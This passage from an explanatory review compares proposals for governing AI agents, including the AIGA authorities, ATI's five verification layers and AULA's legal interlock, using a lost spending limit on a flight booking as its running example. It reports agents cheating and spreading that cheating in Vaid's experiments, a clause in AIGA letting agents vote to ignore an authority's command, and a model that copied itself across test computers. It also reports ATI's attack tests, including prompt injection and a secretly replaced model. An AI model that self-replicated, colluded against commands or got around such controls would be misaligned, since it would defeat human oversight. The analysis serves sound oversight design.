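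Another addition is *certification*, in which someone vouches for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes sensitive data. The paper cites the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others. Certification appeals most to companies that need to look better than they are, so a weak certifier for agents could make matters worse.

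*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper by South and other contributors, is narrower. It surveys existing standards for identity and authorization and the problems that remain. One concern, which Reid and colleagues repeat, is that identity systems could lock customers into a single vendor. If the assistant's deployer uses one vendor's identities and the agency uses another's, they may be unable to check each other's agents even though both products work well.

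Reid and colleagues wrote their August 2026 report after consulting companies that use agents. For each kind of failure, they list possible controls and say whether the deployer could apply them, a group of companies with shared rules could, or nobody can yet. They don't prescribe a particular set. All four works can help check whether a system has left something out, but none is a system that a company could install or test.

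### AIGA and its regional authorities

The most centralized of the detailed designs comes from Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*. It sorts agents into five risk tiers:

| Tier | Examples in the draft | How the agent proves its controls are intact | Approval of critical actions | Check-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, minimal | Chatbots, filters | Software check | None, only a later audit | Every 24 hours |
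| T1, low | Coding assistants | Software check and audit | Within 5 seconds, in the background | Every hour |
| T2, medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified or isolated hardware | Within 1 second, in the background | Every 5 minutes |
| T3, high | Critical infrastructure | Several kinds of protected hardware | Within 100 milliseconds, while the agent waits | Continuous |
| T4, restricted | Weaponized systems | No network connection, several parties in control | A person takes part | Real time |

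Every agent runs on top of a *kernel*, software that the agent can't modify. When the agent tries to run code, change a file or use the network, the kernel intercepts the attempt and looks for a rule that allows it. If the kernel finds none, it asks a regional authority, which can allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The kernel then carries out the decision and logs it. It also contains a kill switch.

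At each successful check-in, the authority gives the agent a short-lived token as proof that its controls are still intact. An agent that fails a check-in can end up on a quarantine list, which the authority publishes every 15 minutes. Cloud companies would then refuse to serve it and internet providers would block its traffic. Its operator can appeal to an independent board. The regional authorities check one another's logs every hour, and at least two regions must agree to a high-risk approval.

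One of Aylward's sample rules automatically approves payments of up to $1,000 and sends larger ones to a review board. It would have held the $1,900 seat, but a $950 seat would have gone through despite the traveler's $400 limit. The certificate names the agent's operator, and the draft has no method for passing a customer's limits from one agent to the next.

One doubtful safeguard lets a group of high-risk agents vote to ignore an authority's command if more than 75% of them consider it abnormal. Aylward's example is an order that would shut down a hospital. The group then restricts itself to safe operations and alerts human reviewers, which limits the danger. But agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistake, and in Vaid's experiments cheating spread quickly between agents. A vote among such agents is therefore weak protection against bad commands and could also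 cancel good ones.

The draft also treats a hardware signature as proof that an agent's report honestly reflects its reasoning, which no signature can show. Its rules for approving updates conflict. One rule approves an update if three of five reviewing AIs rate it low-risk, but the next sends it to people if any of the five disagrees, so a three-to-two vote would trigger both.

AIGA had no formal standing at the IETF. Aylward's November 2025 version expired first, and the last update, from January 2026, expired on July 30. Aylward calls the protocol practical and economically viable but gives no test results or cost figures.

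### ATI and its five layers

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, go furthest toward testing a combination of parts. They work at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, and have released their software for anyone to use. ATI has no central authority. Each organization issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with the organizations it deals with. The design has five layers, which Nguyen and Husain call planes:

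1. *Identity* checks that the agent signed the request with its own key.
2. *Trust* checks that a recognized organization issued a valid certificate for that key.
3. *Attestation* checks that the agent is running the approved model, tools and standing instructions.
4. *Policy* checks each attempt to read or change data.
5. *Accountability* blocks nothing but records each allowed action in a signed, hash-chained log.

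The researchers simulated eight universities, each with agents for admissions, financial aid and similar offices. Two of the universities took part in the attack tests. There were 14 attacks, each in five wordings, against agents running on five models, with three repetitions. The researchers added one layer at a time:

| Layers in use | Attacks stopped | Example of an attack that the new layer stops |
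|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | |
| Identity | 49% | An outsider without a key: from 20% to 100% |
| Identity and trust | 61% | An unrecognized certificate: from 56% to 100% |
| The first three | 76% | A secretly replaced model: from 0% to 100% |
| The first four | 84% | A repeated transaction: from 15% to 75% |

The 43% in the first row is the share of attacks that the models themselves refused. Nguyen and Husain did not test three of the attacks at every stage, so they filled in some of the values behind the overall figures by reasoning. The other 11 attacks show a similar gain, from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded 91% of the time without ATI and 92% with it. All the checks together took about 174 millionths of a second per request, which is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

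The average of 84% depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Agents resisted prompt injection 52% of the time with all the blocking layers on and 51% with none. An attacker who noticed this would choose prompt injection. Several other attacks were almost direct tests of a particular check, so the check's success against them is not surprising. The result for replaced models is still valuable, because the substitute behaved normally and only a check of the running model could expose it.

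The experiment was also easier than real use. All eight universities ran inside one program, so no organization had to rely on another's report over a network. A panel of five models judged the outcomes, and four of them were also being tested. The agents used older and mostly small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current models might refuse more of the attacks. In the released version, the caller's own computer reports which model is running, so a compromised computer could report the wrong one.

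ATI would have blocked the traveler's booking regardless of price, because its rules let one organization's agents read another's data but not change it, and a booking changes the airline's data. The airline would need a rule that allows bookings within a verified limit, which requires the delegation tokens that the simulation left out. ATI's log also doesn't yet record who delegated a task to whom, so the reviewer in the flight case would find the agency's purchase but not the handover where the limit was lost.

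### AULA and its legal documents

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Natasha Blycha and six coauthors, proposes a legal framework called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A person or company registers each agent and signs a mandate that software can read. The mandate states what the agent may do, when it must ask permission, and who is responsible for it. Companies that deal with each other also sign a contract in the same form, which sets rules for their agents and for who pays when something goes wrong.

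Before an agent acts, a program called the *legal interlock* compares the action with these documents. It allows the action, denies it or refers it to the responsible person. If that person approves, the interlock carries out exactly the action they approved. Afterwards, a shared system can compare both companies' records to check that they applied the same version of the contract and reached consistent decisions.

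If the traveler's $400 limit were in the assistant's mandate and the contracts required each company to pass it on, the interlocks should catch the $1,900 purchase. If a contract omitted that duty, the agency's agent might act only on the agency's own mandate, and the limit would be lost as before. The paper acknowledges that the system is only as good as its drafting, and that a badly drafted system can do more harm than it prevents. It also predicts that lawyers will need new skills to write these documents.

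AULA connects technical controls to legal responsibility better than the other designs, but much of it is unfinished. The format in which an agent would present its authority to another company is not yet fully specified. A supercomputer simulation comparing AULA with existing controls is under way, and its results will appear in a separate paper. The simulation can test whether agents break fewer rules, but not whether a court would accept the documents or whether a small company could afford them.

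### What the proposals cover

In this table, "main" means that a part is one of the proposal's main measures, "some" means that the proposal covers it incompletely, and a dash means that the proposal contributes little or nothing to it. "Cross-border reach" means arrangements for parties in different countries.

| Proposal | Identity | Responsible party | Delegation | Records | Monitoring | Technical enforcement | Remedy | Cross-border reach |
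|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visibility into AI Agents* | Main | Some | – | Main | Main | – | – | – |
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | Main | Main | Some | Some | Main | Main | Main | – |
| OpenID Foundation white paper | Main | Some | Main | Some | – | Some | – | – |
| AIGA, by Aylward | Main | Some | – | Main | Main | Main | Some | Main |
| ATI, by Nguyen and Husain | Main | Some | Some | Main | Some | Main | – | Some |
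| AULA, in *Law at the Speed of AI* | Main | Main | Main | Main | Some | Main | Some | Some |
| Reid and colleagues | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Some | Some |

A proposal marked "main" across its whole row may still not be ready to use. Reid and colleagues cover nearly everything because they list controls, while ATI has more gaps but is the only proposal with published test results.

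### Do the gaps matter in practice?

The existing proposals are weakest on remedy and cross-border reach. Only *Infrastructure for AI Agents* makes remedy a main measure, and its method for undoing an action doesn't settle who pays if the action can't be undone. Some of this gap is harmless, because contract law and card disputes already provide ways to get money back. But the traveler lacks access to the evidence. A company can demand another company's records under a contract, while someone who bought one ticket may need a lawyer to see them. AULA comes closest to solving this because it lets the parties to a transaction see the record, but it leaves ordinary law to deal with harm to anyone outside the contract.

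The gap in delegation matters more in the flight case because the fault occurred in delegation. AIGA and ATI have strong controls on actions but no complete way to carry the traveler's limit across three companies. Narrower proposals could supply missing parts: AIMS for identity, the delegation framework by South and colleagues, the IETF audit architecture for records, and the US practices for incidents. Someone would still have to connect them and add what they omit, such as which model is behind an AIMS identifier.

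Monitoring has a gap when many agents cause harm together. If 180 assistants each hold a seat on the same flight, each can have a valid identity and permission. AIGA's authority might notice the pattern among agents it has certified. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace monitor all its participants' agents and pause them automatically if something goes wrong. On the open internet, nobody can observe all the agents involved. Reid and colleagues add that even an operator that noticed such a problem might not know whether the law would protect it for halting other companies' business.

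Cross-border reach is limited even where the table shows some. AIGA's design includes authorities in several regions, but the draft assumes countries will create and obey them. If the traveler is in France, the agency in Canada and the airline in Singapore, ATI can verify the signatures in all three places but can't determine which country's courts should hear the dispute.

A $395 flight that arrives after the traveler's meeting would still satisfy a price limit under any of these designs. AULA lets people write terms that need interpretation, such as "suitable for the meeting", but somebody has to think of the term beforehand, and the software has to judge correctly whether a flight meets it.

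### One mandatory system or many standards

The argument for a single compulsory system is that it would cover more agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that AULA would reduce harm more as a larger share of agents registered, because an unregistered agent has no mandate that anyone can check. The paper compares registration with existing rules for companies, vehicles and ships. Registration gives an injured person someone to pursue, even though it doesn't prevent every accident.

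Separate standards are already causing problems. Banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, according to an American Banker article cited in the paper. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley attributed this to the lack of agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorized, and deciding who is liable. Banks therefore refuse careful start-ups as well as fraudsters. A single accepted system would let the start-ups prove that they are legitimate.

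Opponents of a single system can point to the power it would create. An AIGA authority could cut off all of an operator's revenue by quarantining its agents. A government might use that power against a news service, or an official might use it to favor a local company. Aylward requires several regions to sign any order that shuts down a whole class of agents. This is a real protection, but a much weaker one if the regions' governments cooperate, and an individual operator whose agents are wrongly quarantined can only appeal.

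The paper argues that AULA's registry would have to be independent of every company that develops or deploys agents, because nobody should judge their own case. But Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's protocols, still maintains them. Governments that adopted AULA would depend on Nooriam for specifications, testing and certification unless an independent standards body took over, which the paper suggests could happen.

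ATI avoids a central authority, so an attacker who takes over one organization's certificate system can impersonate only that organization's agents. The disadvantage is that every pair of organizations that deal with each other must exchange keys. Eight organizations that all deal with one another need 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 exchanges, and 10,000 need almost 50 million. Few companies deal with everyone, but even with 50 partners each, 10,000 companies would need 250,000 exchanges. A small agency would probably join a large platform that had already made these exchanges, which would give the platform much of the central power that ATI was meant to avoid.

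Small developers could also struggle with the cost of compulsory certification. AIGA requires a risk assessment, tests in the authority's own environment and repeated checks, and an agent that gets a new model needs human review and recertification. If each certification cost $50,000, a company with a million bookings a year would pay five cents per booking, while one with 1,000 would pay $50. If review took two weeks and the small company changed models every month, it would spend almost half the year waiting. The risk tiers help, since a simple chatbot faces far fewer requirements than a trading bot, but a booking agent that spends money may not qualify for the lightest requirements.

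A common standard with several competing issuers seems a better starting point than one compulsory operator. Let's Encrypt made encrypted websites nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically and for free, and Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do something similar for agents. The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check in seconds that someone controls a web domain, while linking an agent to a real company takes more work. Competing issuers also need outside supervision because, as the TRUSTe case shows, the least demanding one may otherwise attract the worst customers.

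Legal requirements are easier to justify for particular actions than for all agents. A law could require a traceable principal and a usable record for large payments or access to medical data, and let companies choose any approved way to provide them. A hobbyist's fare-search agent would need neither. This would leave some harmful agents unregistered, but most of the compliance costs would fall on the actions with the greatest potential loss.

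Neither approach covers an agent whose operator refuses to take part. Reid and colleagues note that an undeclared agent can use the entrance meant for people. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an Anthropic experiment on a test network that the researchers had made trivially easy to break into. An openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in four of five trials. An agent that spreads like this has no operator who will register it or switch it off.

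AULA would deny such an agent payments, data and computing power wherever a registered company required a credential. The agent could still use computers it had broken into, so ordinary network security would have to stop it there.
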